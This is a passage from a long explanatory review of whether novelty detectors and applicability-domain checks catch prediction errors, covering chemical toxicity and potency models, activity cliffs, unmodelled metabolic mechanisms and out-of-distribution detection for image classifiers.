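Ordering the undecided pairs at random gets half of them right and gives an AUROC of 0.797, while ordering them all correctly gives 0.959. The forest's class probability scored 0.87, so it ordered about 73% of these pairs correctly. Cosine distance scored 0.81, or about 54%, so it was barely better than chance at telling right predictions from wrong ones within the same predicted class. These percentages are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

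The same arithmetic explains why the measures score similarly on some data sets. For molecules that act on FXa, a protein involved in blood clotting, the forest was right about 95% of the time in both classes, so even a random order gives an AUROC of 0.954. On a data set of liver effects, the forest performed poorly, its class probabilities were unreliable, and no measure scored above 0.59. The choice of measure mattered most for problems of intermediate difficulty.

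Klingspohn and colleagues also plotted the error rate on the Ames data against each measure. For the 30% of predictions with the highest confidence, the forest's error rate was below 10%, and it rose sharply in the 10–20% with the lowest confidence. With the novelty measures, the error rate either rose only slightly from the most to the least familiar molecules or showed no significant trend.

### Why an isolated molecule can be an easy case

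Suppose molecules are toxic when their fat solubility exceeds 3 on some scale, and the training molecules have values between 1 and 5. A new molecule with a value of 9 is far from all of them, but if the trend continues, the classifier correctly labels it toxic. A molecule at 3.1 is close to many training molecules, yet a small error in the classifier's decision boundary puts it in the wrong class.

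Klingspohn and colleagues give this as the main reason for their result. Some isolated molecules are misclassified because the class boundary is poorly defined where data are scarce. Others are isolated because they lie deep inside their own class's region. A detector that doesn't use labels cannot distinguish these cases. They add that distances are hard to interpret with hundreds of descriptors, which may also have weakened the novelty measures. They still consider novelty detection useful for discovering that a project has moved into a new region of chemical space, but not for reducing the error rate.

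Using the training labels can make distance more informative. Toplak and colleagues tested ten reliability scores on 20 data sets where the model predicts a number rather than a class. One score is the average error on the nearest training molecules, each predicted by a model trained without it. Another measures how much the prediction for a new molecule changes when the model is retrained with that molecule included at a deliberately altered value. Scores like these could predict errors better than distances in descriptor space, but the best choice depended on the data and the type of model.

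Toplak and colleagues set a threshold for these scores by shuffling the measured values among the training molecules and retraining the model. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the molecules and their values, and scores that estimate the model's errors can change as a result. A pure distance score stays the same because it depends only on the molecules' input features, which shuffling doesn't alter.

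Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability*, criticise the habit of drawing a boundary around a model's domain and showing that predictions are more accurate inside it. The domain can still contain "holes" where the model is unreliable. Their method surrounds each training molecule with a sphere and accepts new molecules that fall inside any sphere. It shrinks the sphere if an ensemble of models disagrees about the training molecule or predicts it incorrectly. For example, a training molecule with a reliability of 10.5% loses 89.5% of its sphere's radius.

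Aniceto and colleagues also tested a density-based detector on a model that predicts whether P-glycoprotein, a transport protein, carries a given molecule. The relation between the detector's score and the model's accuracy reversed on an external data set. A trend that holds for one set of molecules may therefore not hold for another.

### Most errors can lie inside the domain even when the outside is riskier

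In *Odor-Sight*, Sobral, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts whether a molecule has a smell. They trained it on 3,781 molecules and tested it on 420 others. The model is a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer updates the list of numbers that represents an atom, using the lists of the atoms bonded to it. After three layers, an atom's list reflects its surroundings up to three bonds away.

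The novelty detector works on these third-layer lists, so it operates in feature space rather than input space. For each atom in a new molecule, it computes the mean distance to the five nearest atoms in a sample of 25,000 training atoms. The molecule's score is the largest of its atoms' mean distances. Sobral and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, and the detector accepted 380 of the 420 test molecules.

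| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 345 | 35 | 9.2% |
| Rejected | 34 | 6 | 15.0% |

The error rate was 1.63 times as high outside the domain as inside it, but 35 of the 41 errors lay inside. The detector rejected 40 molecules (9.5%) and caught six errors (14.6%), at a false alarm rate of 9.0%. Picking 40 molecules at random would catch 3.9 errors on average, and at least six about 18% of the time, so the difference in error rates is weak evidence that this threshold does better than chance.

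To catch most errors, the detector would need a far larger ratio between the error rates of rejected and accepted predictions. The accepted molecules include 35 errors, so catching half of all errors would require 35 of the 40 rejected predictions to be wrong.

The score looks better without the threshold. Its AUROC for ranking wrong predictions above right ones was 0.738, so many of the errors had fairly high scores that still fell below the cutoff. The AUROC fell to 0.51 when Sobral and colleagues computed the score from a different layer, the final representation, which pools all the atoms.

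The detector rejected only two of six molecules chosen for being structurally distant from typical scents. One that it accepted was the cancer drug imatinib, whose atoms have surroundings similar to those in the training molecules. Imatinib is dissimilar to the training molecules when whole-molecule fingerprints are compared, so whether it counts as novel depends on how molecules are represented.

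### Using distance to check the model's confidence

The benchmark by Klingspohn and colleagues mostly used random splits, so its test molecules came from the same collections as the training molecules. Companies use these models on molecules that their chemists have yet to design, which may differ from everything in the training set. Confidence estimates can be misleading for such molecules, because their calibration, like the guarantees of conformal prediction, depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

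Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested whether a novelty detector can show where a model's uncertainty estimates are less reliable. They distinguish unreliable estimates from unreliable predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 100 unfamiliar molecules are active, and 70 of them are. If it gave each a 70% chance, the user would expect about 30 mistakes. If it gave each a 95% chance, the user would expect about 5 and get 30.

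The detector, nUNC, works in input space. It represents each molecule by a fingerprint of 1,024 yes-or-no entries that record which small fragments the molecule contains. To get the distance between two molecules, it divides the number of entries that are "yes" for both by the number that are "yes" for at least one, then subtracts the result from one. If two molecules have 40 "yes" entries each and share 30, the distance is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4.

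The detector averages this distance over the three nearest training molecules and compares the result with the same average for each training molecule. Suppose the training averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. On a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, 5% of values lie above 0.56, so the detector places a new molecule averaging 0.60 outside the domain.

Hosni and colleagues trained random forests on public data for 45 biological targets and on two collections from the agrochemical company Syngenta. They used two methods to quantify the forests' uncertainty, one for class predictions and one for numerical predictions. To imitate real use, they tested the forests on molecules that were either newer than the training molecules or from different structural clusters.

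The table shows how often performance was worse outside the domain than inside. Each range covers several performance metrics and, for some of the data, two test sets. "Significant" means that performance was worse outside the domain and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Data | Predictions worse outside | Significant | Uncertainty estimates worse outside | Significant |
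|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL classes, 12 targets | 67–83% | 17–50% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| Tox21 classes, 12 targets | 25–100% | 0% | 67–100% | 0% |
| ChEMBL numbers, 21 targets | 85–100% | 0–5% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta soil persistence, 4 periods | 0–75% | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Syngenta fat solubility, 4 periods | 100% | 50–75% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

The differences usually went in the expected direction, but few were statistically significant. In the Tox21 toxicity data, the detector placed only 4 to 20 molecules of each test set outside the domain, so even a real difference would be hard to confirm. Hosni and colleagues attribute the results that went in the opposite direction to chance. They acknowledge that earlier studies disagree on whether predictions and uncertainty estimates get worse for unfamiliar molecules, and suggest that the choice of data and metrics explains part of the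 disagreement.

The clearest example concerns error margins that should contain 68% of the true values. For an enzyme called COX-2, the margins contained 69% of the values in a random test set but only 61% in a test set from different structural clusters. In the Syngenta data on fat solubility, the average share of values within the margins exceeded 68% inside the domain in two of the four periods and came very close in a third. Outside the domain, it never reached 68%. On the Syngenta data, the detector therefore separated molecules with reliable margins from those whose margins were too narrow.

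But the domain can exclude most of the molecules that a company cares about. In the later ChEMBL test sets, 57–96% of the molecules fell outside the nUNC domain, compared with 5–11% in random test sets. Predictions inside the domain weren't always useful either. Hosni and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive molecules, for 240 combinations of target, test set and random seed in the public classification data. Inside the domain, 58 of the 240 values were no better than guessing. Some of these test sets contained very few active molecules, which may partly explain the poor results.

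These results support a narrower use of novelty detection than the one Klingspohn and colleagues tested. The confidence estimate separates likely errors from likely successes, and the distance check flags cases where that estimate may no longer be calibrated.

### Validity, reliability and decidability

Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016), in *Applicability domain*, had already argued that the applicability domain combines several ideas that chemists should keep apart. They divide it into validity, reliability and decidability, which chemists who use the framework check in that order. Validity is confidence in the model, and concerns whether it suits this kind of molecule. Reliability is confidence in the prediction, and concerns whether the training data contain enough similar molecules to support it. Decidability is confidence in the decision, and concerns whether the evidence favours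 one answer clearly enough to act on it.

A molecule can pass one check and fail the next. If it has many close neighbours, half of them toxic and half harmless, the prediction may be reliable in this sense because the 50% probability is well founded, but it doesn't support a decision. If a molecule has no close neighbours, a stated probability of 99% is not much use, because there is no nearby data to check the model's probabilities against. Hosni and colleagues note that common applicability-domain methods cover the first two checks, while uncertainty estimates cover decidability.

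In *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* (2025), Jacob, Parker and colleagues applied the framework to a model that predicts whether a plastic is biodegradable. They had only 48 polyesters to train on. Their validity check was a bounding box over chemical fragments, which rejects a polymer that contains a fragment absent from the training set or lacks one that every training polymer has.

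To check reliability, Jacob and colleagues left out each polymer in turn and measured its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours. The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated for the 19 polymers with a similarity below 0.8, so the researchers recommend discounting predictions in that range. The probabilities for the other 29 matched the observed results better. The decidability check then rejects predictions with a probability close to 50%, with a threshold that depends on how many predictions the user can do without.

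Jacob and colleagues then made ten new polymers. Seven passed the validity and reliability checks, and the model misclassified three of them. The other three failed the validity check, and the model misclassified them all. Those three were structurally very similar to the training polymers, so a similarity check alone could have accepted them. Half of the six errors were on polymers that had passed both checks, though Jacob and colleagues caution that the numbers are too small to estimate an error rate.

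Adding the decidability check would catch an error inside the domain only if the model's predicted probability indicated some uncertainty. The familiar-looking molecule that the liver turns into a poison gets a confident prediction, so it passes all three checks.

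## Why do chemical models make large errors on familiar molecules?

A chemical model can be badly wrong about a familiar molecule for at least three reasons. A small change in structure may cause a large change in the property, the molecule may act through a mechanism that the model leaves out, or the laboratory may have measured the property wrongly. These errors all look the same in a table of results, because in each case the prediction disagrees with the measurement even though the training set contains similar molecules. But they need different remedies. For example, a chemist can correct a bad measurement by repeating it, but that won't help when a small change in structure really does cause a large change in the property.

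### Activity cliffs

Codeine differs from morphine only in having a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) where morphine has a single hydrogen. Both drugs act on the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells. In 2011, Donna Volpe and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration reported how tightly various opioids bind to it. Morphine would occupy half of the receptors at a concentration of about 1.2 nanomolar. Codeine would need about 734 nanomolar, roughly 630 times as much.

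Chemists usually put such concentrations on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference is one log unit. Morphine and codeine are 2.8 log units apart. If a model trained on morphine and its potent relatives predicted a similar value for codeine, it would be wrong by a factor of several hundred. A nearest-neighbour detector would accept codeine because the training data contains many similar molecules.

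Chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. In a 2006 editorial, *On Outliers and Activity Cliffs*, Gerald Maggiora argued that cliffs are one reason QSAR models often disappoint. Most modelling methods fit a smooth surface to the data, assuming that similar molecules have similar properties. A slide by the chemist Hugo Kubinyi repeats Maggiora's comparison of activity landscapes to the cliffs of Bryce Canyon, in Utah. A molecule that the model gets badly wrong may therefore be across a cliff from its neighbours, rather than a laboratory mistake or a molecule from outside the model's domain.

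Maggiora also stressed that the choice of descriptors determines which molecules are neighbours, so an activity cliff may disappear when a chemist uses different descriptors.

### How much accuracy do cliffs cost?

Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) ran the most widely used test of this argument in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. They collected measured potencies of molecules against 30 proteins from ChEMBL, a public database. They called two molecules a cliff pair if their potencies differed at least tenfold and at least one of three measures put their similarity above 90%. The measures compared the molecules' fragments, their central scaffolds and the text strings that encode their structures. Any molecule in a cliff pair counted as a cliff molecule.

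The researchers trained 24 kinds of model on each protein's data, 720 models in all. They divided the molecules so that training and test sets contained similar structures and similar shares of cliff molecules. For each descriptor set, they also compared how far the test and training molecules were from their five nearest training neighbours, and found no significant difference. A novelty detector would therefore have had little basis for flagging the test molecules as a group.

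These figures come from the 2023 *Correction* to the paper, because a software bug had mislabelled some cliff pairs in the original. The *Correction* reached the same conclusions. Cliff molecules made up 9% to 54% of the molecules, depending on the data set. Van Tilborg and colleagues measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives extra weight to large mistakes. On cliff molecules, this error ranged from 0.58 to 1.74 log units, depending on the protein and the model.

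The most accurate method on average was a support vector machine that used fragment fingerprints. Its error was only 0.08 log units larger on cliff molecules than on the whole test set, which is a factor of 1.2 in potency. For the protein JAK1 the difference was 0.32 log units, but that test set had only about 13 cliff molecules.

The average gap of 0.08 understates the effect somewhat, because the whole test set includes the cliff molecules. If they make up 40% of the test set and have an error of 0.78, against 0.70 overall, then the error on the remaining molecules is 0.64. The gap between the two groups is therefore 0.14, a noticeable difference, but molecules without cliff partners still contribute half of the total squared error.

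One likely reason the penalty is modest is that a molecule needs only one cliff partner to count as a cliff molecule. It may have a dozen other relatives with potency close to its own, and these pull the prediction towards the right value. Codeine, for example, would be easier to predict if the training set contained several other opioids with the same methyl group.

More recent models are more accurate, but they haven't closed the gap between cliff and non-cliff molecules. Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties*, used the same 30 data sets to test models that learn from millions of artificial tables how to fill in a missing column. A chemist gives such a model a table of the training molecules and their potencies, and it predicts the missing potencies without further training. Their best combination was the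 most accurate, or statistically tied for it, on all 30 data sets, but the models still didn't perform equally well on the two kinds of molecules.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, built a harder test by splitting as many cliffs as possible, with one molecule in the training data and the other in the test data. They sorted the test molecules into four groups by the severity of their worst cliff with a training molecule. The table shows their results for Lipophilicity, a collection of 4,200 molecules with measured fat solubility. Errors are averages of absolute error in log units. The last column gives the rank correlation between a molecule's error and its similarity to the closest training molecule. A value of −1 means that errors always shrink as similarity rises, and 0 means no relation.

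| Model | Error, mildest cliffs | Error, most severe cliffs | Ratio | Correlation of error with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-Mol | 0.343 | 0.614 | 1.79 | −0.10 |
| MoleculeFormer | 0.377 | 0.669 | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| ViSNet | 0.384 | 0.585 | 1.53 | −0.04 |
| EMPP | 0.474 | 0.686 | 1.46 | −0.11 |
| GotenNet | 0.453 | 0.620 | 1.37 | −0.01 |

All five models made larger errors where the cliffs were most severe, while similarity to the closest training molecule barely predicted the size of the error. The design somewhat exaggerates the second result because it favours test molecules with close relatives in the training set, which reduces the variation in similarity. Cliff severity itself correlated only weakly with individual errors (0.11 to 0.19).

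The other data sets provide weaker evidence. In FreeSolv, which has only 67 test molecules, three of the five models did better on the most severe cliffs than on the mildest. Hu and colleagues also report errors at least 15% higher in the cliff regions of QM9, a large collection of computed properties. But the "cliff" pairs there have average similarities of 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the paired molecules are hardly similar.

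Cliff severity can't replace novelty as an alarm, because calculating it for a new molecule requires that molecule's measured value. This reliance on measured values also makes the benchmark results partly a matter of definition, because a molecule whose value differs sharply from its neighbours' is bound to be hard for any method that learns from neighbours.

However, severity is known for the training molecules, and Hu and colleagues used it to give the more severe ones more weight in training. For Uni-Mol on Lipophilicity, this reduced the ratio of errors between the most and least severe groups from 1.78 to 1.25, and the overall error from 0.506 to 0.457. So at least some of the error near cliffs came from how the models learned, and chemists can reduce it without new measurements.

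### Cliff or bad measurement?

Random measurement error can also produce an apparent cliff. Suppose two molecules have the same potency, and each is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 log units. The difference between the two measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.71 log units, and about 16% of such pairs will appear to differ at least tenfold. If the standard deviation of each measurement is 0.3, the share falls to about 2%. Van Tilborg and colleagues cleaned their data before looking for cliffs, but they dropped a molecule for inconsistent measurements only if the standard deviation of those measurements exceeded 1 log unit.

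Sheridan, Karnachi and colleagues (2020) noted in *Experimental Error, Kurtosis, Activity Cliffs, and Methodology* that a given method predicts some data sets very well and others poorly, even when the test molecules are a random sample of the same collection. They compared three possible explanations: experimental error, the distribution of the activities, and the prevalence of activity cliffs.

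To separate these explanations, Sheridan and colleagues combined their in-house data with artificial variants. In some variants, structure entirely determined activity, so a perfect model could in principle make no errors. In others, they changed the distribution of activities or added a known amount of noise. For every type of data set, measures of cliffs were the best guide to how predictable the data were. Several modern methods were equally bad at predicting molecules on cliffs, as were models using some alternative descriptors.

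This appears to support Maggiora, but the measures of cliffs could not distinguish real cliffs from those created by measurement error. Adding noise to a smooth data set increases the number of apparent cliffs and lowers accuracy, so the cliff measure correlates with a loss of accuracy that the noise caused. The result shows that neighbours with conflicting values limit prediction, but not how much of the conflict comes from chemistry and how much from measurement error.

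Sheridan and colleagues also looked at splits by time, where the model learns from older molecules and predicts newer ones. In these splits, differences in how the two sets covered chemical space mattered at least as much as cliffs or uncertain measurements. This supports novelty detection, because a company that keeps making new kinds of molecules will see many errors on molecules that are unfamiliar to the model, and a distance check has some chance of flagging those.

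A chemist can't simply delete the suspicious values. *Experimental Errors in QSAR Modeling Sets* reports an experiment with simulated measurement errors. When each molecule was held out in turn for testing (cross-validation), the molecules that a model predicted badly tended to be the ones with simulated errors. But removing them and retraining did not improve predictions for new molecules, which the paper attributes to overfitting. A genuine cliff also produces a large cross-validation error, so deleting every outlier would remove some of the most informative molecules too.

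Noise also distorts the evaluation of the detectors. Suppose a model classifies 90% of molecules correctly and the laboratory mislabels 5% at random. The model and the laboratory will disagree on 14% of the molecules: 9.5% where only the model is wrong and 4.5% where only the laboratory is. Nearly a third of the recorded errors are then laboratory mistakes, which no detector that takes molecules as input could identify. Even a perfect detector of the model's own mistakes would appear to have an error recall of 68%. *Uncertainty estimation for QSAR models using machine learning methods* (Founti, 2019) reports a related difficulty. The performance of models trained to estimate other models' errors depended in part on bias in the original measurements.

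### A mechanism missing from the model

Fish toxicity is a clear example of errors from an unmodelled mechanism, because toxicologists have a simple model for chemicals without such a mechanism. Almost any organic chemical is toxic at a high enough concentration, because it dissolves in the fatty membranes of cells and disrupts them. *The PrecisionTox chemical library* describes this baseline toxicity as the minimum that any chemical has.

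A baseline model predicts this minimum from one descriptor, the octanol–water partition coefficient K_OW. To measure it, a chemist shakes the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and divides its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. Armitage, Arnot and Van-Egmond (2022), in *Exploring an underlying assumption of baseline toxicity QSARs for fish*, list several such models, including one that Könemann published in 1981:

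log(1/LC50) = 0.87·log K_OW + 1.13.

The LC50 is the concentration that kills half of the fish, here in moles per litre. Armitage and colleagues point out that these equations do not explicitly account for how the fish's metabolism changes the chemical.

Allyl alcohol, a small molecule with a double bond next to the carbon that carries its alcohol group, is nearly 10,000 times as toxic as the baseline model predicts. Its log K_OW is about 0.17, which is ordinary for a small alcohol. The equation gives 0.87 × 0.17 + 1.13 = 1.28, which corresponds to an LC50 of 53 millimoles per litre, or about 3 grams per litre. The measured LC50 for the fathead minnow, a common test fish, is 0.0055 millimoles per litre, or about 0.3 milligrams per litre. The other equations that Armitage and colleagues list give factors of about 6,600 and 13,000.

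The measured toxicity of allyl alcohol comes from QsarDB, a public repository of chemical models, which also includes predictions from two neural networks by Drgan and colleagues (2016). The measured value is 2.26 on a logarithmic scale. One network predicted 1.01 and the other 0.32, underestimating the toxicity 18-fold and 88-fold. Both networks had allyl alcohol in their training set, so its distance to the training data was zero. These errors are consistent with the smoothness bound, which includes the model's error at the training point. A likely cause is that networks of this type group similar molecules and predict similar values for each group, so one exceptional molecule has little influence on the prediction.

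QsarDB labels allyl alcohol a pro-electrophile, meaning that the body turns it into an electrophile, a molecule that readily bonds with electron-rich parts of other molecules, including proteins. *Read Across of 90 Day Rat Oral Repeated Dose Toxicity* cites strong evidence that an enzyme, alcohol dehydrogenase, oxidises allyl alcohol to acrolein, which is highly reactive. Epoxides need no such conversion, because their strained rings react directly with proteins. Lipnick, Watson and Strausz (1987) compared the toxicity of six epoxides in goldfish with a baseline model's predictions. The fish died at concentrations 2.8 to 985 times lower than predicted.

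Reactive chemicals are common enough to matter. Nendza, Müller and Wenzel divided 555 organic compounds from the US Environmental Protection Agency's fathead minnow database into 447 with baseline toxicity and 108 (19%) with excess toxicity. A novelty detector that uses only log K_OW and has a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 5 of the 108, unless the reactive compounds have unusual log K_OW values.

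Toxicologists can find these compounds with the toxic ratio, which is the LC50 predicted by the baseline model divided by the measured LC50. *Comparison of Toxicities to Vibrio fischeri and Fish* describes how they use this ratio to identify reactive chemicals. But calculating it requires the experiment that the model was meant to replace.

### Domains for known mechanisms

In the mid-2000s, toxicologists began to include mechanisms in the applicability domain. In 2005, Sabcho Dimitrov and colleagues proposed checking a molecule in stages. The first stages compare its physicochemical properties and structural fragments with those of the training molecules, much as a novelty detector does. A later stage checks whether the molecule has the reactive groups assumed in the model to cause the effect. If metabolism matters, a program also simulates it by applying known metabolic reactions to the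 molecule, and the assessment accounts for how reliable the simulation is.

In 2006, Aynur Aptula and David Roberts proposed defining the domains of reactive chemicals by the type of reaction they undergo with proteins. Molecules that react in the same way share a domain even if they look quite different, while similar-looking molecules can belong to different domains. A separate model for each domain predicts toxicity from how readily the domain's chemicals undergo that reaction.

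Given allyl alcohol, the program detects an alcohol group on a carbon next to a double bond and simulates its oxidation to acrolein. It then identifies acrolein as an electrophile and reports that the baseline model does not apply. *Read Across of 90 Day Rat Oral Repeated Dose Toxicity* explains that only primary and secondary alcohols of this kind can undergo this oxidation. In a tertiary alcohol, the carbon that carries the alcohol group has no hydrogen for the enzyme to remove.

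Toxicologists found the same sharp distinction when they tested a series of closely related alcohols, which have a triple bond in place of the double bond, on fathead minnows. Seven tertiary alcohols were about as toxic as the baseline model predicted, while eight primary and secondary ones were 7 to 4,600 times more toxic than predicted. A rule that checks whether the alcohol is tertiary would have separated the two groups. A general similarity measure would rate all the molecules as much alike, because they are all small alcohols with a triple bond.

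A rule that requires the triple bond to be next to the alcohol group would miss two other alcohols in the same tests, in which the bond was one carbon further away. These alcohols were 320 and 160 times as toxic as predicted, and the toxicologists had to propose an additional activation step to explain why. A domain based on mechanisms therefore covers only those that someone has already identified, usually after a surprising experimental result. If the program finds no reactive group, the molecule may be harmless, or it may act through a mechanism that is missing from the program's list.

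Chemists can also look for where a model is unreliable without knowing the mechanism, by checking which kinds of molecules it has got wrong before. In 2024, researchers did this for five published models from QsarDB. Three predicted how molecules interact with the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts, and two predicted how well molecules pass through membranes. The researchers used decision trees to divide the molecules into subgroups with different error rates. The predictions that the applicability domain had wrongly marked as reliable were overwhelmingly in the subgroups with the highest error rates.

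This result is less surprising than it may sound, because a small subgroup with a high error rate can contain most of a model's errors. Suppose a model errs on half of the 100 molecules in a subgroup and on 5% of the other 900. The subgroup contains 50 errors and the rest contain 45. If an applicability domain accepts 90% of the molecules in both groups, more than half of the errors it lets through will be in the subgroup, which is a tenth of the data. But the result does show that the published domains failed to exclude these subgroups, even though a decision tree could find them.

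This check requires measured values for enough molecules in each subgroup, so it is not novelty detection. It also requires fresh test molecules, because a tree can always find some subgroup with a high error rate by chance. But it can reveal a problem before anyone understands the cause. A cluster of alcohols whose values the model underestimated would have been a good reason to suspect a missing mechanism and measure more alcohols.

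### Can better descriptors expose the mechanism?

Sometimes a molecule's description omits the relevant difference. Many molecules exist in forms that have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space, which common fingerprints don't record. When preparing their data, van Tilborg and colleagues removed an average of 9.74% of the molecules because each had the same fingerprint as a molecule with a different structure, and public databases often record the spatial arrangement inconsistently. If two such molecules do differ in potency, a model needs a fingerprint that includes the arrangement to tell them apart.

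Adding the right descriptor helps the model much more than it helps the novelty detector. Suppose a chemist adds an entry to a fingerprint that states whether metabolism can turn the molecule into an electrophile. A model can learn to rely heavily on this entry. Now suppose two molecules have 40 "yes" entries each, and each has one that the other lacks, one of these being the new entry. They share 39 of the 41 entries that are "yes" for at least one of them, so the distance between them is 1 − 39/41 = 0.05, and a detector that weighs all entries equally will still rate them as nearly identical.

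A new kind of measurement can also reveal what a compound's structure doesn't make obvious. Abe, Miyao and Bajorath (2026) tested this in *Accurate prediction of activity cliff compounds based on bioactivity profiles*, using 105,059 compounds that laboratories had screened in 171 assays, each an experiment on a particular protein. They grouped the compounds into series that share a core and differ only in a small attached group. For a given assay, they put all active members of a series into the training set and all inactive members into the test set, or the reverse. Every test compound then had close relatives in the training set, all with the opposite label.

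Most models that used structural fingerprints did worse than guessing on these test compounds, because they gave each one the label of its relatives. A novelty detector could not catch these errors, because the test compounds are as familiar as they could be. However, the test was deliberately designed to mislead the models, and their typical balanced accuracy was around 60% when Abe and colleagues kept whole series together.

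Abe and colleagues then described each compound by its results in 121 other assays instead of its structure. The typical balanced accuracy on the hostile split rose only to about 55%, but it was much higher for some assays. It reached 82% for an enzyme called SUMO1/sentrin specific peptidase 7, and nearly all of the useful information came from a single assay on a closely related enzyme. More measurements helped only if one of them involved much the same biology as the assay being predicted. For the 13 assays with the best results, the 10 most similar assays worked about as well as all 121, while models given 10 random ones did no better than guessing.

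A toxicologist can add information about a mechanism to the descriptors only if someone suspects that mechanism. For example, they can test a chemical together with liver enzymes and include the result.

Codeine is also a real example of a cause outside the molecule. The drug binds so weakly to the opioid receptor that much of its effect comes from morphine, which the liver enzyme CYP2D6 makes from part of the dose. Some people inherit no working version of this enzyme and get little pain relief from codeine. Others have extra copies of its gene and can produce dangerous amounts of morphine from an ordinary dose. Adding codeine's conversion to morphine to the descriptors would improve the model's predictions for the average patient, but the model would still be wrong about patients whose enzyme is missing or unusually active.

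## Do detectors of unusual images catch an image classifier's errors?

With image classifiers, researchers can easily test separately whether a detector recognises unusual inputs and whether it catches errors. They can train a classifier on one collection of photographs, then add pictures from another collection or damage some of the originals, so they know which images are unusual and which ones the classifier got wrong. Most work on out-of-distribution detection has measured only how well detectors recognise unusual images. Several papers since 2022 have also counted the classifier's errors, and a detector that does well at one task often does badly at the other.

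### Detectors that work on pixels

Bishop's rule, which rejects inputs where the training density is low, works badly on images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs. Similarly, a model trained on small grey pictures of clothes gave handwritten digits a higher density than unseen clothes (1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96, where lower means denser). The reversal for house numbers was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher density.

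Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal in a simplified version of the model largely by the average and spread of pixel values in the two collections. The house numbers have a similar average to the photographs but vary less around it, much like the narrow bell curve inside the wide one in Zhang and Wischik's counterexample.

A more accurate density model would not necessarily detect more. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives a one-dimensional example. Ordinary and foreign inputs both follow bell curves with variance 1, but the ordinary inputs have mean 0 and the foreign inputs have mean 2. A detector that uses the correct density for ordinary inputs rejects inputs far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that uses a badly wrong density, centred far to the left, rejects the inputs furthest to the right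 and has an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong density does better only because the foreign inputs happen to be on the right.

Pixel distances between images are unreliable too. *Testing the Test* (2026) reports experiments on three collections of labelled images, including CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. The researchers left out one class at a time, fitted standard detectors to the remaining classes, and checked whether the detectors rated the omitted class as more novel. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for some CIFAR-10 classes but below 0.5 for others, meaning that the detectors tended to rate those omitted classes as less novel than the training classes. Reversing the score would correct these failures but make the detectors fail on the classes they had handled well, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar image will appear.

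This happens because classes overlap in pixel space. A photo of a frog on sand can be closer in pixel values to a photo of a dog on sand than to one of a frog in a pond. The researchers measured the overlap as the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. This share was high for CIFAR-10 and low for pictures of clothes, where the detectors behaved more consistently.

### From pixels to features and class probabilities

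Many researchers therefore use the classifier's own calculations to detect unusual images. A typical network turns the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features. Its final layer converts the features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

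The simplest monitor applies Bishop's reject option to the largest of these probabilities, here 67%. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the total that the softmax divides by. Raising the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises this logarithm from 2.41 to 4.41. The energy score therefore keeps information about the logits' overall size, which the softmax removes.

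Other monitors measure distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. If the features have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 counts as half a unit in the first direction and four units in the second.

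The softmax probability measures how far one class scores above the others, so it is a confidence estimate, although papers often call all of these methods OOD detectors. The feature monitors benefit from what the network has learned about its classes, but training doesn't push the network to learn distinctions it doesn't need to tell those classes apart.

### Even a perfect detector of foreign images would miss errors

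Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how many errors a monitor would catch if it recognised foreign images perfectly. They used three collections: CIFAR-10, the similar but more finely divided CIFAR-100, and the house numbers. For each collection they took two classifiers with different network designs, and combined the ordinary test images with nine sets of foreign ones:

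- Three sets came from other collections and contained only classes that the classifier had never learned.
- Three contained ordinary images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated.
- Three contained adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered almost imperceptibly to make the classifier fail.

This gave 27 foreign data sets and 54 combinations of data set and classifier. The researchers knew which images were foreign, so they simulated a detector that flagged exactly those. Even for new classes, its median error recall over 18 combinations was below 0.93, and it was lower for the altered and adversarial images.

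The errors a perfect detector misses are on ordinary images, which it accepts by definition. One of the classifiers, for CIFAR-10, correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary test images, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the images are two, three and four times as bright. The table shows how a perfect detector would perform on 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 foreign images, calculated from these figures.

| Foreign images | Classifier's accuracy on them | Error recall | False alarm rate |
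|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Four times as bright | 37.9% | 91% | 29% |
| Three times as bright | 55.2% | 88% | 37% |
| Twice as bright | 80.4% | 76% | 46% |

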